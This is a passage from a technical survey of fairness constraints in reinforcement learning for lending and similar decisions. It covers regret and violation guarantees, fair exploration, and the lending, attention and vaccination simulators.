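This condition is quadratic, and the set of occupancy measures that satisfy it is not convex, so the average of two permitted solutions may violate it. Suppose that under one plan 80% of people with a certain score are qualified at the second step, and the lender approves them all. Under another plan 40% are qualified, and the lender refuses them all. If equally many people have that score under each plan, averaging the two occupancy measures gives a population that is 60% qualified, in which two thirds of the qualified people and a quarter of the unqualified are approved. A lender that sees only the score could not produce these different approval rates, because everyone in this population has the same score.

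Non-convexity can mislead a solver that improves a policy in small steps. Return to group 2 in the example, and suppose the lender now knows nothing about individual applicants. Accepting a share $a$ of them at the first step earns $-0.2a$ per member and raises the qualified share to $0.4 + 0.3a$. Accepting a share $b$ at the second step then earns $b(0.6a - 0.2)$. The total is

$$-0.2a - 0.2b + 0.6ab.$$

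Refusing everyone earns 0 and accepting everyone earns 0.2. But if the lender starts by refusing everyone, any small increase in $a$, $b$ or both loses money. If the lender raises the two rates together, the total stays negative until both rates pass two thirds. A local search that starts near refusal would therefore settle on not lending to group 2.

Demographic parity happens to help in this case. When both groups have the same two rates, gains from group 1 cancel the first-order losses from group 2, and the average reward becomes $0.5ab$. Raising both rates together then increases the reward immediately.

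The difficulty exists without any fairness rule. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) proves that finding the best randomized policy is NP-hard even for a decision maker that observes nothing. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the decision maker sees only part of the state. NP-hard means that no known method solves every such problem in time polynomial in its size.

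Moderately large problems can still be manageable. Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space*, derived the same kind of quadratic condition for discounted problems and solved it with standard software. They tested it on mazes with up to 199 states in which the program could see only the eight neighbouring cells. Their method earned about as much reward as two alternatives, and its running time grew much more slowly than that of the closest competitor, which wrote its quadratic constraints in terms of values instead of occupancy measures. On problems with a discount factor of at least 0.9999, the solver failed to reach even a local optimum in about 15% of cases when it used the value-based constraints. The tests included no fairness constraints, but they suggest that the choice of variables affects how quickly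 and reliably the solver works.

### Whether any policy satisfies the rule

Approving everyone satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity at every step, because both groups then have an approval rate of 100%. This holds however scores change afterward and however badly the lender has estimated the transitions, as long as each group has some qualified members. Deng and colleagues use this policy to show that their problem always has a solution. The policy may lose a lot of money, but a solver can start from it and look for a better one.

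Rules about people's states, however, can be impossible to satisfy. Valdrighi and colleagues consider a rule requiring equal shares of qualified people in the two groups. In the example where these shares start at 60% and 40%, they differ by 20 points at the first step whatever the lender does, so a strict limit at every step has no solution.

A capacity limit also rules out approving everyone. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) notes that banks can lend only a certain amount in any period, and once the money is used up, approving more people from one group means approving fewer from the other. If the lender can't approve every applicant at some step, it needs another starting point. It can use a lottery that gives everyone the same odds, such as one in ten when there is room for 10% of applicants, because any policy that ignores applicants' characteristics approves both groups at the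 same rate.

Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) prove in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* that the lender can reach any approval rate in any group by accepting everyone above a cut-off and drawing lots only among those exactly at it. The lender can therefore fill all of its places and satisfy demographic parity while still favouring the most promising applicants within each group.

Under a capacity limit, equal opportunity can drastically reduce the number of qualified applicants who get loans if the lender knows much more about one group. Suppose each of two groups has 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 are qualified, and the lender can make only 100 loans. It can identify every qualified person in group 1 but knows nothing about individuals in group 2. The table shows the expected results.

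| Rule | Places for group 1 | Places for group 2 | Qualified people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 50.5 |
| Equal opportunity | about 1 | about 99 | about 2 |

To give qualified members of both groups equal chances, the lender has to give nearly all its places to random picks from group 2. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the ratio between the best unconstrained result and the best fair one can grow without limit. They propose counting only the qualified people whom the lender could have reached by giving a group all the places. In the example, this count is 100 for group 1 and an expected value of one for group 2, so the revised rule splits the places evenly, as demographic parity does. Their analysis covers a single round, and a per-step rule could cause such a loss at every step.

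### Learning the policy from data

So far the lender has known how people's scores and qualifications change. Deng and colleagues assume the lender must learn this over many episodes. Before episode $k$, their algorithm estimates the transitions and rewards from past records and solves the constrained problem with those estimates. It then applies the resulting policy to collect more records.

The estimates come from counting. Let $N^g_k(s,a)$ be the number of times someone from group $g$ in state $s=(x,y)$ has received decision $a$. If the lender has approved 200 qualified people with low scores and 90 of them had high scores at the next step, it estimates the probability of that transition as 45%. People may leave partway through an episode, as long as someone remains to provide data at the next step.

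Counting alone could trap the lender in its early habits, because it learns little about decisions it rarely makes. The algorithm therefore adds a bonus to the estimated reward for each state and decision:

$$b^g_k(s,a) = \min\left\{2H,\ 2H\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(16SAHk^2/\delta)}{N^g_k(s,a)}}\right\}.$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The bonus makes a rarely tried decision look attractive and shrinks as that decision is tried more often. It starts out much larger than any real reward, which is at most 1. With eight steps, ten states, two actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the bonus in episode 1,000 is about 11 after 100 observations and still 1.1 after 10,000.

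The bonus follows Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, who studied limits on the total use of resources such as fuel. They add a bonus to the reward and subtract it from the estimated resource use, so that untested plans look both better and cheaper. Parity needs a different correction, because an error in either direction can create a false gap. Deng and colleagues instead loosen the constraint on both sides. For demographic parity, the tolerance is

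$$\hat c_k = \frac{2}{k} + \sum_g H\sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(16S^2AH^2k^3/\delta)}{N^{g,\min}_k}},$$

where $N^{g,\min}_k$ is the count for the group's least observed combination of state and decision. The formula is wide enough that, with high probability, the best truly fair policy still passes the test under the estimated transitions. The solver then cannot reject that policy because of an estimation error.

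This protection can leave the constraint without effect for many episodes. A gap between two approval rates cannot exceed 1, so a tolerance above 1 permits any policy. With one person per group in each episode and the sizes given above, the tolerance would still be at least 1.6 after 262,144 episodes. More people per episode would lower it faster. For equal opportunity, the tolerance also depends on the lowest estimated chance that someone will be qualified at the next step. If that chance is 10%, the formula divides by roughly 0.01. When data are too scarce, the algorithm sets the tolerance to 1.

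Finally, the algorithm requires a minimum approval probability at every score, $\eta_k = k^{-1/3}$ in episode $k$, so that the lender keeps observing what happens after approval, even to people who look unprofitable. The minimum is 50% in episode 8, 10% in episode 1,000 and 1% in episode 1,000,000. A capacity limit can make this requirement impossible to meet. For example, a lender with room for 10% of applicants could not meet it before episode 1,000.

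### The guarantees and their conditions

Deng and colleagues measure regret as the average reward per step that the policy in episode $k$ loses against the best fair policy $\pi^*$. With $R_h(\pi)$ for the expected reward at step $h$,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(k) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\bigl(R_h(\pi^*) - R_h(\pi_k)\bigr).$$

The violation is the average gap over the same steps, computed with the true transitions. After enough episodes, and with high probability,

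$$\mathrm{Regret}(k) = O\Bigl(Hk^{-1/3}\sqrt{HS\ln(S^2AH^2k^3/\delta)}\Bigr), \qquad \mathrm{Violation}(k) = O\Bigl(k^{-1/3}\sqrt{HS\ln(S^2AHk^3/\delta)}\Bigr).$$

The notation $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors. Ignoring the slowly growing logarithm, both bounds fall as $k^{-1/3}$, so halving them takes eight times as many episodes. The results hold for both fairness rules, but only after a minimum number of episodes, which rises steeply as episodes get longer and falls as the number of people in each episode increases. They allow violations in the early episodes, which methods designed to stay fair throughout learning try to prevent.

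The exponent comes from the minimum approval probability. After $k$ episodes, a minimum of $k^{-1/3}$ guarantees on the order of $k \times k^{-1/3} = k^{2/3}$ observations of even the rarest case. Estimation errors shrink as one over the square root of the number of observations, so they fall as $k^{-1/3}$. Brantley and colleagues get a faster rate, $k^{-1/2}$, for average regret, so halving their bound takes four times as many episodes. Their learner sees the full state and its constraints apply to episode totals, so its planning problem is a linear program.

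The guarantees of Deng and colleagues require, among other strong conditions, that every state be reachable from every other in a single step, whatever the decision. For example, a borrower must have some chance of moving from the lowest score to the highest in one month, and some chance of becoming unqualified immediately after repaying. The two-step example breaks this condition because most people in it never change.

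The best fair policy must also give both approval and refusal some minimum probability at every score. Many sensible policies do not, since a lender would normally approve its safest applicants with certainty. The proof uses this condition so that the required minimum approval probability eventually stops excluding the best policy. It also relies on observing refusals regularly, although the algorithm as stated sets a minimum only for approvals.

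Another condition is that the solver finds the best policy for the estimated problem each time. Because that problem is non-convex, the solver may stop at a local optimum or run out of time.

The condition that lenders are least likely to meet concerns data. The policy uses only $x$, but the training records must contain $y$ for everyone, including people whom the lender refused. Valdrighi and colleagues found the same assumption in all the earlier work on long-term fairness that they reviewed. A lender without these records could predict the missing qualifications, but the prediction errors would distort the measured gap. For the rule that compares shares of qualified people, they show that

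$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (r_1\epsilon_1 - r_2\epsilon_2),$$

where $r_g$ is the share of group $g$ that the lender refuses and $\epsilon_g$ is the average error of the predictions for those people. Suppose the lender refuses half of group 1 and overestimates their qualification by 4 points, and refuses 80% of group 2 and overestimates theirs by 10 points. The distortion is $0.02 - 0.08 = -0.06$, so a true gap of 6 points in favour of group 1 would look like perfect equality. To guarantee a true gap of at most $\omega$, it is enough to keep the measured gap and the distortion each below $\omega/2$. The corresponding condition for equal opportunity is stricter.

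### The credit-score experiment

Deng and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulator based on credit scores of non-Hispanic White and Black Americans. They grouped the scores, which came from the US credit-scoring company FICO, into five levels. They took each group's starting scores and the share of people at each level who were qualified from the data, but chose the probabilities of moving between levels themselves. For example, a qualified person at the lowest level had a 10% chance of reaching the top level after an approval and a 6% chance after a refusal.

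The lender's rewards differed sharply between the two groups. In one group, a qualified borrower earned the lender 0.1 times the score and an unqualified one cost it 0.9 times the score. In the other group, the two numbers were reversed. The lender therefore broke even at a 90% chance of repayment in the first group and at 10% in the second. Deng and colleagues say the lender's rewards may be irrational and unfair. Without a constraint, these rewards strongly favor treating the groups differently, so there is a disparity for the fairness rule to correct.

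The reward design also makes parity easier in one respect. Rewards are proportional to the score, which is zero at the lowest level, so the lender neither gains nor loses by approving people there. It can use these approvals to raise a group's approval rate without any immediate loss, which a real lender could not do.

Each episode lasted eight steps. The algorithm updated its policy after 8 episodes, then after 16, 32 and so on, up to 262,144. After every update the researchers evaluated the policy over 8,000 new episodes, and they repeated each experiment five times. A commercial solver, Gurobi, had up to 300 seconds for each optimisation problem.

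They compared the method with two alternatives. One maximised total reward with no fairness rule, and the other subtracted a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared gap at each step, with $\lambda$ set to 1, 10 or 1,000. Both used the same counting and occupancy-measure approach, so the comparison does not cover penalties in deep reinforcement learning.

The main plots show each policy's average return and average violation per step, and so each method's frontier, which is the lowest violation it achieves at each level of return. The penalty method's frontier comes from policies trained with different values of $\lambda$, while the constrained method's comes from policies at successive stages of training. In their 2022 preprint, Deng and colleagues concluded that their method had smaller gaps at a given return for both fairness rules. The 2023 conference version drops that conclusion and reports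 only that the violation settled at a stable level and that results varied much less between repetitions than with the penalty method.

A second test with synthetic data showed the same pattern. In that simulator, people had a 60% chance of being qualified after an approval and a 40% chance after a refusal, whether or not they had been qualified before.

The experiment shows that the algorithm can run on a small problem and produce consistent policies. It is weak evidence for choosing a constraint over a penalty, because testing three penalty weights shows only roughly how well a well-tuned penalty could perform. A stable violation is also a weaker result than the vanishing violation in the theorem, and the plots do not show whether the gap shrinks at the predicted rate.

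The simulator has only ten states per group (five scores times two qualifications). Even so, the solver must handle 320 occupancy variables and 80 conditions that keep qualification hidden, one for each group, score and step. The experiment is not evidence about the much larger problems that call for deep reinforcement learning.

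## Staying fair while the policy is still learning

The guarantees of Deng and colleagues take effect only after many episodes. Early unfairness harms nobody in a simulator, but a lender that learns from real customers can refuse applicants unfairly from the first day, and a fair final policy doesn't help those applicants. Jabbari and colleagues (2017) therefore apply their fairness rule to every decision the learner makes. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) limits the gap between groups' returns in every episode.

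### Why exploration can be unfair

A learner has to try decisions whose results it cannot yet predict. Most algorithms encourage this with a bonus like that of Deng and colleagues, an approach known as optimism. For example, a lender might have records of 10,000 loans to group 1 and 50 to group 2. With a bonus, it favours group 2 only because it has few records of that group. Without one, a few unlucky defaults among the 50 could lead it to refuse group 2 altogether and then collect no data to correct the mistake. In both cases, how the lender treats a group depends on how much data it has rather than on who would repay.

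### A rule for every choice

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Jabbari and colleagues require that, with high probability, the learner's policy $\pi_t$ satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \ \Rightarrow\ \pi_t(a \mid s) \ge \pi_t(a' \mid s)$$

at every step $t$. An action here stands for a choice that affects people, such as which population a firm recruits from. The firm may not favour one population unless recruiting from it has a higher long-term value, and two populations of equal value must have equal chances. The rule uses long-term value because a rule about immediate reward would forbid the firm to accept a short-term loss while it builds up a better pool of applicants.

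An optimal policy can satisfy this rule by picking the best action in each state and choosing with equal probability when several are equally good. The rule is also fairly weak. Jabbari and colleagues point out that a firm could satisfy it by recruiting only from group A whenever A is better, and choosing between the groups with equal probability whenever B is better.

A learner does not know $Q^*$, however, so following the rule makes learning extremely slow. The proof uses a row of $S$ states with two actions. *Right* moves the learner one state along the row, and *left* sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1, and the learner can find out which only by going there.

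If the last state gives a reward of 0.5, both actions are equally valuable everywhere, so the learner must choose between them with equal odds. If the reward is 1, *right* is better. The learner cannot rule out the first case until it has seen the last state, so until then it has to flip a fair coin at every step. Reaching the last state takes $S-1$ *rights* in a row, and a single *left* sends the learner back to the start, so the expected number of steps is $2^S - 2$.

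| States in the row | Steps for an unrestricted learner | Expected steps for a fair learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,022 |
| 20 | 19 | about 1 million |
| 30 | 29 | about 1.1 billion |

With $A$ actions, only one of which leads onward, the time grows as $A^S$. This is a worst case, and a fair learner could stop choosing actions at random much sooner in a process where informative rewards arrive early. But a learner that must obey the rule in every possible process cannot avoid the delay in this one.

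### The approximate rule and what it still costs

Jabbari and colleagues considered two ways to relax the rule. One lets the probability of a worse action exceed that of a better one by up to $\alpha$. The required time is still exponential in the number of states, of order $(A/(1+A\alpha))^S$. With two actions, 20 states and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is about 27,000, and each extra state increases it by two thirds.

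The other relaxation ignores small differences in value:

$$Q^*(s,a) > Q^*(s,a') + \alpha \ \Rightarrow\ \pi_t(a \mid s) \ge \pi_t(a' \mid s).$$

The learner no longer has to distinguish an exact tie from a tiny difference. Because of discounting, rewards in the distant future change an action's value by less than $\alpha$, so the learner only has to look a limited number of steps ahead. That number depends on the discount factor $\gamma$ rather than the number of states.

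When the Fair-E³ algorithm reaches an unfamiliar state, it chooses actions uniformly at random for a fixed number of steps, so it favours none of them. After enough of these random runs, it can estimate the value of every action in that state and treats the state as known. In known states, it discards actions that appear clearly worse than the best one and plans with the rest. If such a plan is likely enough to reach an unfamiliar state soon, the algorithm explores. Otherwise, it collects reward.

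If $\alpha$ is both the fairness tolerance and the target accuracy, Fair-E³ comes close to the best return after a number of steps of order

$$\frac{S^5\, T\, A^{1/(1-\gamma)+5}}{\alpha^6 (1-\gamma)^{12}},$$

leaving out logarithms. Here $T$ is roughly how long the best policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. The count is polynomial in the number of states, but exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$. With two actions, the factor $A^{1/(1-\gamma)}$ is 1,024 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about $10^{30}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. Jabbari and colleagues prove that every learner bound by the approximate rule faces an exponential cost of this kind. They did not try to tighten the other factors, which are also enormous. For ten states, two actions, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula exceeds $10^{27}$ even before multiplying by $T$.

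The approximate rule also provides weaker protection. It allows a firm to always recruit from the same one of two equally good populations, while the exact rule requires the firm to give both an equal chance.

### Keeping the gap between groups within a limit

Satija and colleagues compare groups' returns instead of actions. With $V_g^\pi$ for the expected return of group $g$, every policy used during learning must satisfy

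$$|V_1^\pi - V_2^\pi| \le \omega.$$

The paper calls this demographic parity, but it applies to total rewards over an episode, not to approval rates at each step. The lender's reward can differ from the groups' rewards. In the paper's example, the lender earns profit, while each applicant's reward is the number of loans received.

Uniformly random choice always satisfies the rule of Jabbari and colleagues, but it can break this one, because the same decisions may have different effects on different groups. A learner therefore needs another way to explore safely. Satija and colleagues compute a high and a low estimate of each group's return. Write these as $\overline V_g$ and $\underline V_g$. A policy passes if

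$$\overline V_1^\pi - \underline V_2^\pi \le \omega \quad\text{and}\quad \overline V_2^\pi - \underline V_1^\pi \le \omega.$$

For example, suppose the gap between groups may be at most one loan per applicant, and a policy's estimated returns are 3.0 loans for group 1 and 2.6 for group 2. If each estimate could be wrong by 0.5, the gap could be as large as $3.5 - 2.1 = 1.4$, so the learner rejects the policy. When more data reduce the possible error to 0.2, the largest plausible gap falls to $3.2 - 2.4 = 0.8$, and the policy passes. Among the policies that pass, the learner picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of the lender's reward. This optimism about profit gives it a reason to explore, while the fairness check remains pessimistic because it uses the largest plausible gap.

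Deng and colleagues, by contrast, loosen the fairness limit when data are scarce. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses both approaches for general constraints. It pairs a loosened limit with a guarantee that allows small violations, and a tightened limit with a guarantee of strict compliance.

Early in learning, the estimates may be too uncertain for any policy to pass the test. Satija and colleagues therefore assume that the learner starts with a policy whose gap is at most a known number $\omega_0 < \omega$. The learner uses this policy until its largest plausible gap falls to $(\omega + \omega_0)/2$. By then, policies close to it also pass the test, so the learner can begin to improve.

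For the lender, the starting policy could be to approve everyone. Both groups then receive the same number of loans and $\omega_0 = 0$, but the lender may lose a lot of money while it collects data. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that having a fair starting policy is a strong assumption, but they argue that a learner with no information and no fair policy cannot rule out unfair decisions in its first episode.

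Under this assumption they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy breaks the limit in any episode. With $G$ groups, $S$ states per group, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the total regret is at most of order

$$\frac{H^3}{\omega-\omega_0}\sqrt{G^3S^3AK} \;+\; \frac{H^5G^5S^3A}{\min\{\omega-\omega_0,\,(\omega-\omega_0)^2\}},$$

again without logarithms. The first term grows as $\sqrt K$, so the average loss per episode falls as more episodes pass. The second covers the time spent on the starting policy and does not grow with $K$. A starting policy that only just meets the limit is costly, since halving a small margin $\omega - \omega_0$ doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

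### Tests on small problems

Satija and colleagues tested the method on River Swim, a standard exercise in which a swimmer tries to move along seven positions to a large reward at the far end. They created two groups, one of which moves forward less reliably. Without a fairness limit, the best policies return 3.19 for one group and 0.42 for the other. Over 20,000 episodes, the method used three unfair policies, while a learner that treated its estimates as exact used about 2,500.

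These results do not come from the method as the theorem describes it. The theorem adds to each reward, and subtracts from it, an allowance of

$$(1+GSH)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4G^2S^2AHK/\delta)}{N}}$$

after $N$ observations. With the sizes used in River Swim and $\delta = 0.1$, the allowance is still about 4.7 after 20,000 observations, although the reward itself is never above 1. Satija and colleagues say that the learner would need millions of episodes before it left the starting policy. They multiplied the allowance by 0.0003, and the learner then switched after about 200 episodes. All three unfair policies appeared around the time of this first switch. The experiment supports the general idea of pessimism about fairness, but the proof does not cover an allowance this small.

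In a second test, a bank lent to two groups over five steps. Refusals could lower the credit scores of the disadvantaged group but not those of the other. The best policy without a fairness limit earned the bank 13.64, and the best fair policy earned 13.58, about 0.4% less. The learner, again with a much smaller allowance, had almost no violations. The result was similar whether the disadvantaged group made up 10%, 50% or 90% of applicants.

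The limit protects groups only on the reward it measures. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained the method on one River Swim task and then measured the groups' returns on a closely related task with a different reward. The policy was about as fair on the first task as the one from their multi-task extension, but it clearly broke the limit on the second. The extension applies the test to every task at once, and it also needs a starting policy that is fair on all of them.

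### Tests with neural networks

For larger problems, Satija and colleagues give each group its own neural network and update one group at a time. They predict the new gap from the old one and the average advantage of the proposed change, with an allowance for error that grows with the size of the change. The exact update would take too much computation, so they built two approximations on PPO. FOC-PPO finds the best permitted small change and then fits the network to it. Lagrangian-PPO penalizes the gap using two multipliers, one for each direction. The theorem about zero violations does not extend to either approximation.

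One set of experiments used Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The three "groups" were the standard robot, one with feet twice as large and one with ten times the friction. Each method ran with ten random seeds. With a limit of 10,000 on the gap in returns, which no method could exceed, ordinary PPO earned slightly more than the fair versions. With a limit of 1,000, ordinary PPO exceeded it, while both fair versions stayed within it throughout training. When tested on new random seeds, the fair versions trained with a limit of 500 sometimes exceeded it, but their gaps were much smaller than those of ordinary PPO.

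The other task shows what happens without a fair starting policy. Small and large agents had to find their way through a maze, and only the small ones could use a short cut. The gap between the two groups was limited to 0.5. Even the untrained policy took small agents to the goal faster, so every method broke the limit early in training. The two fair methods later brought the gap down to 0.5 and kept it there, partly by holding the small agents back until the large ones had learned to reach the goal. Satija and colleagues warn against using their algorithms where this kind of levelling down would be unacceptable. They also note that they chose the benchmarks to check how the algorithms behave, and that fairness is not a real concern in most of them.

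### Whether errors may cancel

A guarantee about total violation may let one episode make up for another. Suppose neither of two groups may be favoured by more than 5 percentage points, which gives one constraint for each group. A learner favours group 1 by 15 points in odd episodes and group 2 by 15 points in even ones. It exceeds the limit for group 1 by 10 points in each odd episode and is 20 points below that limit in each even one, so the signed total over two episodes is −10. The total for group 2 is also −10. By this measure the learner stays within its allowance, although it breaks one of the limits by 10 points in every episode.

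Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish this weak measure from a strong one, which counts only the positive part of each violation:

$$\text{weak} = \sum_{k=1}^K v_k, \qquad \text{strong} = \sum_{k=1}^K \max\{0, v_k\},$$

where $v_k$ is the amount by which episode $k$ exceeds the limit, and is negative if the policy is within it. Most earlier guarantees for methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier used the weak measure. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces this to oscillation, in which the policy keeps swinging from one side of the limit to the other. The average of all the policies settles down, but the people in any one episode face a single policy. The linear-programming methods that Efroni and colleagues analysed do not have this problem.

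Total regret can also hide errors, because an unfair policy may earn more than the best fair one, and its negative regret then offsets losses from other rounds. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that, in problems with a single decision per round, the amount offset this way is at most a fixed multiple of the total constraint violation.

Müller and colleagues damp the oscillation by rewarding randomness in the policy and penalising large multipliers. Theirs was the first efficient method of its type with a guarantee under the strong measure. The guarantee is loose, with regret and violation of order $K^{0.93}$ over $K$ episodes. For a million episodes, that is about 380,000 if the constant factor is 1. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) lowers both bounds to order $\sqrt K$, or 1,000 under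 the same assumptions. Some new work still gives only weak guarantees. For example, the $\sqrt K$ bound in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies to a running total that can fall below zero.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents FlexDOME, an algorithm whose total strong violation hardly grows with the number of episodes. FlexDOME tightens the limit by a safety margin that shrinks as $k^{-1/6}$, slowly enough to cover the learner's remaining errors. In exchange, its regret is of order $K^{5/6}$, or 100,000 on the same scale. A policy strictly within the limit must exist, but the learner does not need to know it.

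The violation can still be large even if it hardly grows. The proof allows the largest possible violation in every early episode, and the number of such episodes rises at least as fast as the ninth power of the episode length. Zuo and colleagues used five-step episodes in their experiments, for which that factor alone is almost 2 million. They multiplied the safety margin by 0.00001 in those experiments, much as Satija and colleagues reduced their allowance. On random problems with 20 states, violations stayed near zero, and the reward was slightly lower than with the leading alternative.

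A learner with a safe policy can also use it more gradually. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) mixes a baseline policy into each episode with a weight that may change over time. This adds at most the episode length times the sum of the weights to the regret.

These results on cancellation concern constraints in general, not fairness, but they should carry over to a limit on the gap between groups' returns, since that gap is also linear in the occupancy measure. They do not cover the per-step rules with hidden qualification, which are not linear.

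| Promise | Example | Unfairness it still allows | What it requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed total grows slowly | Early Lagrangian methods | A violation in every episode, if the errors cancel | A policy strictly within the limit exists | Regret of order $\sqrt K$ |
| Violation vanishes | Deng and colleagues | Early violations, and a total that can grow as $K^{2/3}$ | Records of everyone's qualification, including people refused | Average loss falls only as $K^{-1/3}$ |
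| Total violation is bounded, without cancellation | Zuo and colleagues | Early violations, up to a possibly huge constant | A policy strictly within the limit exists | Regret of order $K^{5/6}$ |
| No violation of a return gap, with high probability | Satija and colleagues | Gaps up to the limit, and differences that the reward does not measure | A known starting policy with a known margin | Regret of order $\sqrt K$, and a long wait before improvement |
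| No violation of the approximate rule on actions, with high probability | Jabbari and colleagues | Favouring an option worth up to $\alpha$ less | No starting policy, because random choice is fair | Steps exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$ |

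## Penalising a gap that builds up over a whole episode

Satija and colleagues limit the gap between groups' returns during learning. Wen, Bastani and Topcu earlier studied the same kind of limit with discounted returns in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, mainly for a bank that already knows how its decisions affect people. They too call this limit demographic parity. In their loan example, an applicant's reward is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal.

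Their version of equal opportunity compares only people who are qualified at the start. The bank's decisions cannot change the number of these people, so this rule avoids the changing denominators that make equal opportunity hard to impose at every step. If nobody changes group or qualification, both limits are linear in the occupancy measure, and the bank can find the best fair policy with a linear program.

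For larger problems, the algorithm is a random search. It draws a batch of policies at random and estimates each one's profit and gap from simulated episodes. If enough of them meet the limit on the gap, it keeps the most profitable of those. Otherwise it keeps the policies with the smallest gaps. It then draws the next batch from a distribution closer to the policies it kept. The search may settle on a local optimum, but with enough simulated episodes any policy it returns meets the limit with high probability.

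Wen and colleagues tested the approach on simulated loan applicants. For each applicant the bank keeps two numbers, $m$ and $n$, which work like counts of past repayments and defaults, and it estimates the chance of repayment as $m/(m+n)$. A repayment adds 1 to $m$ and a default adds 1 to $n$. A refusal adds a fixed amount to $n$, because the researchers assume that refusals damage people's finances. If that amount is 0.5, the estimate for an applicant with $m=3$ and $n=1$ changes from 75% to 80% after a repayment, 60% after a default or 67% after a refusal.

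They compared their method with two banks that ignore these dynamics. An optimistic bank, which assumed that its decisions change nobody's situation, learned unfair policies. A conservative bank, which prepared for the worst possible change at every step, learned fair policies that performed poorly. Knowing the dynamics therefore helped. A bank that doesn't know them could estimate the transitions by first making random decisions, which give everyone the same odds. But the number of random episodes it needs grows with the fourth power of the episode length and the square of the number of states, so this soon becomes impractical.

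### Three simulators

Deep reinforcement learning research on this problem has repeatedly used three simulators. *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) presented the lending and attention simulators, and *Fair treatment allocations in social networks* (Atwood, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2019) presented the vaccination simulator. The table describes the versions in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2022). The fairness measures use totals since the start of the episode.

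| Simulator | State | Action | Reward | Fairness measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Each group's distribution of credit scores, and the current applicant's group and score | Approve or refuse | Change in the bank's cash | Gap between groups in approval rates among people who would repay |
| Attention | Incident rate at each site | Divide a fixed number of attention units among the sites | Incidents discovered, minus a quarter of those missed | Largest gap between sites in the share of incidents discovered |
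| Vaccination | Each person's health: susceptible, infected or recovered | Vaccinate one person or nobody | Share of people who are not infected | Gap between two communities in vaccinations per new infection |

In the lending simulator, applicants arrive one at a time from two groups, one of which starts with lower scores. Each repayment moves a small part of the borrower's group to a higher score, and each default moves a small part to a lower one.

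In the attention simulator, the number of incidents at a site varies randomly around the site's incident rate. Two units of attention at a site with seven incidents discover two and miss five. Each unit also lowers the site's rate by 0.1 for the next step, while the rate at a site with no attention rises by 0.1.

In the vaccination simulator, a susceptible person with $k$ infected contacts becomes infected with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance of infection from one contact. With $p=0.5$, two infected contacts give a 75% chance. A vaccine moves a susceptible person directly to the recovered state and has no effect on a person in any other state. The network represents 34 members of a real karate club.

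Atwood and colleagues compared people's expected sick days instead of vaccinations. In the karate club, vaccinating the best-connected people first cut total sick days from 58 to about 25, but people in middling network positions then fared worst. Even without vaccines, one of the two communities did slightly better than the other, so equal vaccinations per infection do not guarantee equal health.

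D'Amour and colleagues used the lending simulator to test whether one-step analysis predicts long-run results. They compared a lender that maximised profit with one that also equalised approval rates among qualified applicants at each step. As Srinivasan (2020) explains in *ML-fairness-gym*, the second lender gave the disadvantaged group many more loans, partly by sometimes lowering its cut-off. But the gap in credit scores became wider than under the profit-maximising lender, so which lender was better for that group depends on whether loans or credit scores matter more. Checking any single step would have missed this wider gap. It would also have missed that equal rates at each step did not add up to equal rates over the whole simulation, for the same reason as in the example of the blue and red loan applicants.

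According to VentureBeat, the developers warn that the simulators are not meant to be highly realistic and that the best policies in them may not work as well in the real world.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

The simplest way to train a policy for these measures is to change the reward. Let $\Delta_t$ be the gap computed from the totals up to step $t$, and let $\omega$ be the largest gap the designers will tolerate. Reward-penalty PPO, or R-PPO, trains on

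$$r_t - \zeta \max(0,\ \Delta_t - \omega),$$

where the weight $\zeta$ sets how much reward the policy should give up to reduce the gap. Yu and colleagues object that this weight is hard to justify, and that a policy may learn to avoid penalties without achieving the overall goal.

The penalty also depends on when a gap appears. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the gap stays at 0.25 for the last ten steps of an episode, the penalties add up to $2\zeta$. If the same gap appears only at the last step, the penalty is $0.2\zeta$, although both episodes end equally unfairly. R-PPO therefore enforces something close to anytime fairness, which suits cases where delay harms people but is stricter than a rule about final totals. Early gaps can also be mostly due to chance. If the first qualified applicant from one group gets a loan and the first from the other does not, the gap is already 1.

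### Adjusting the advantage

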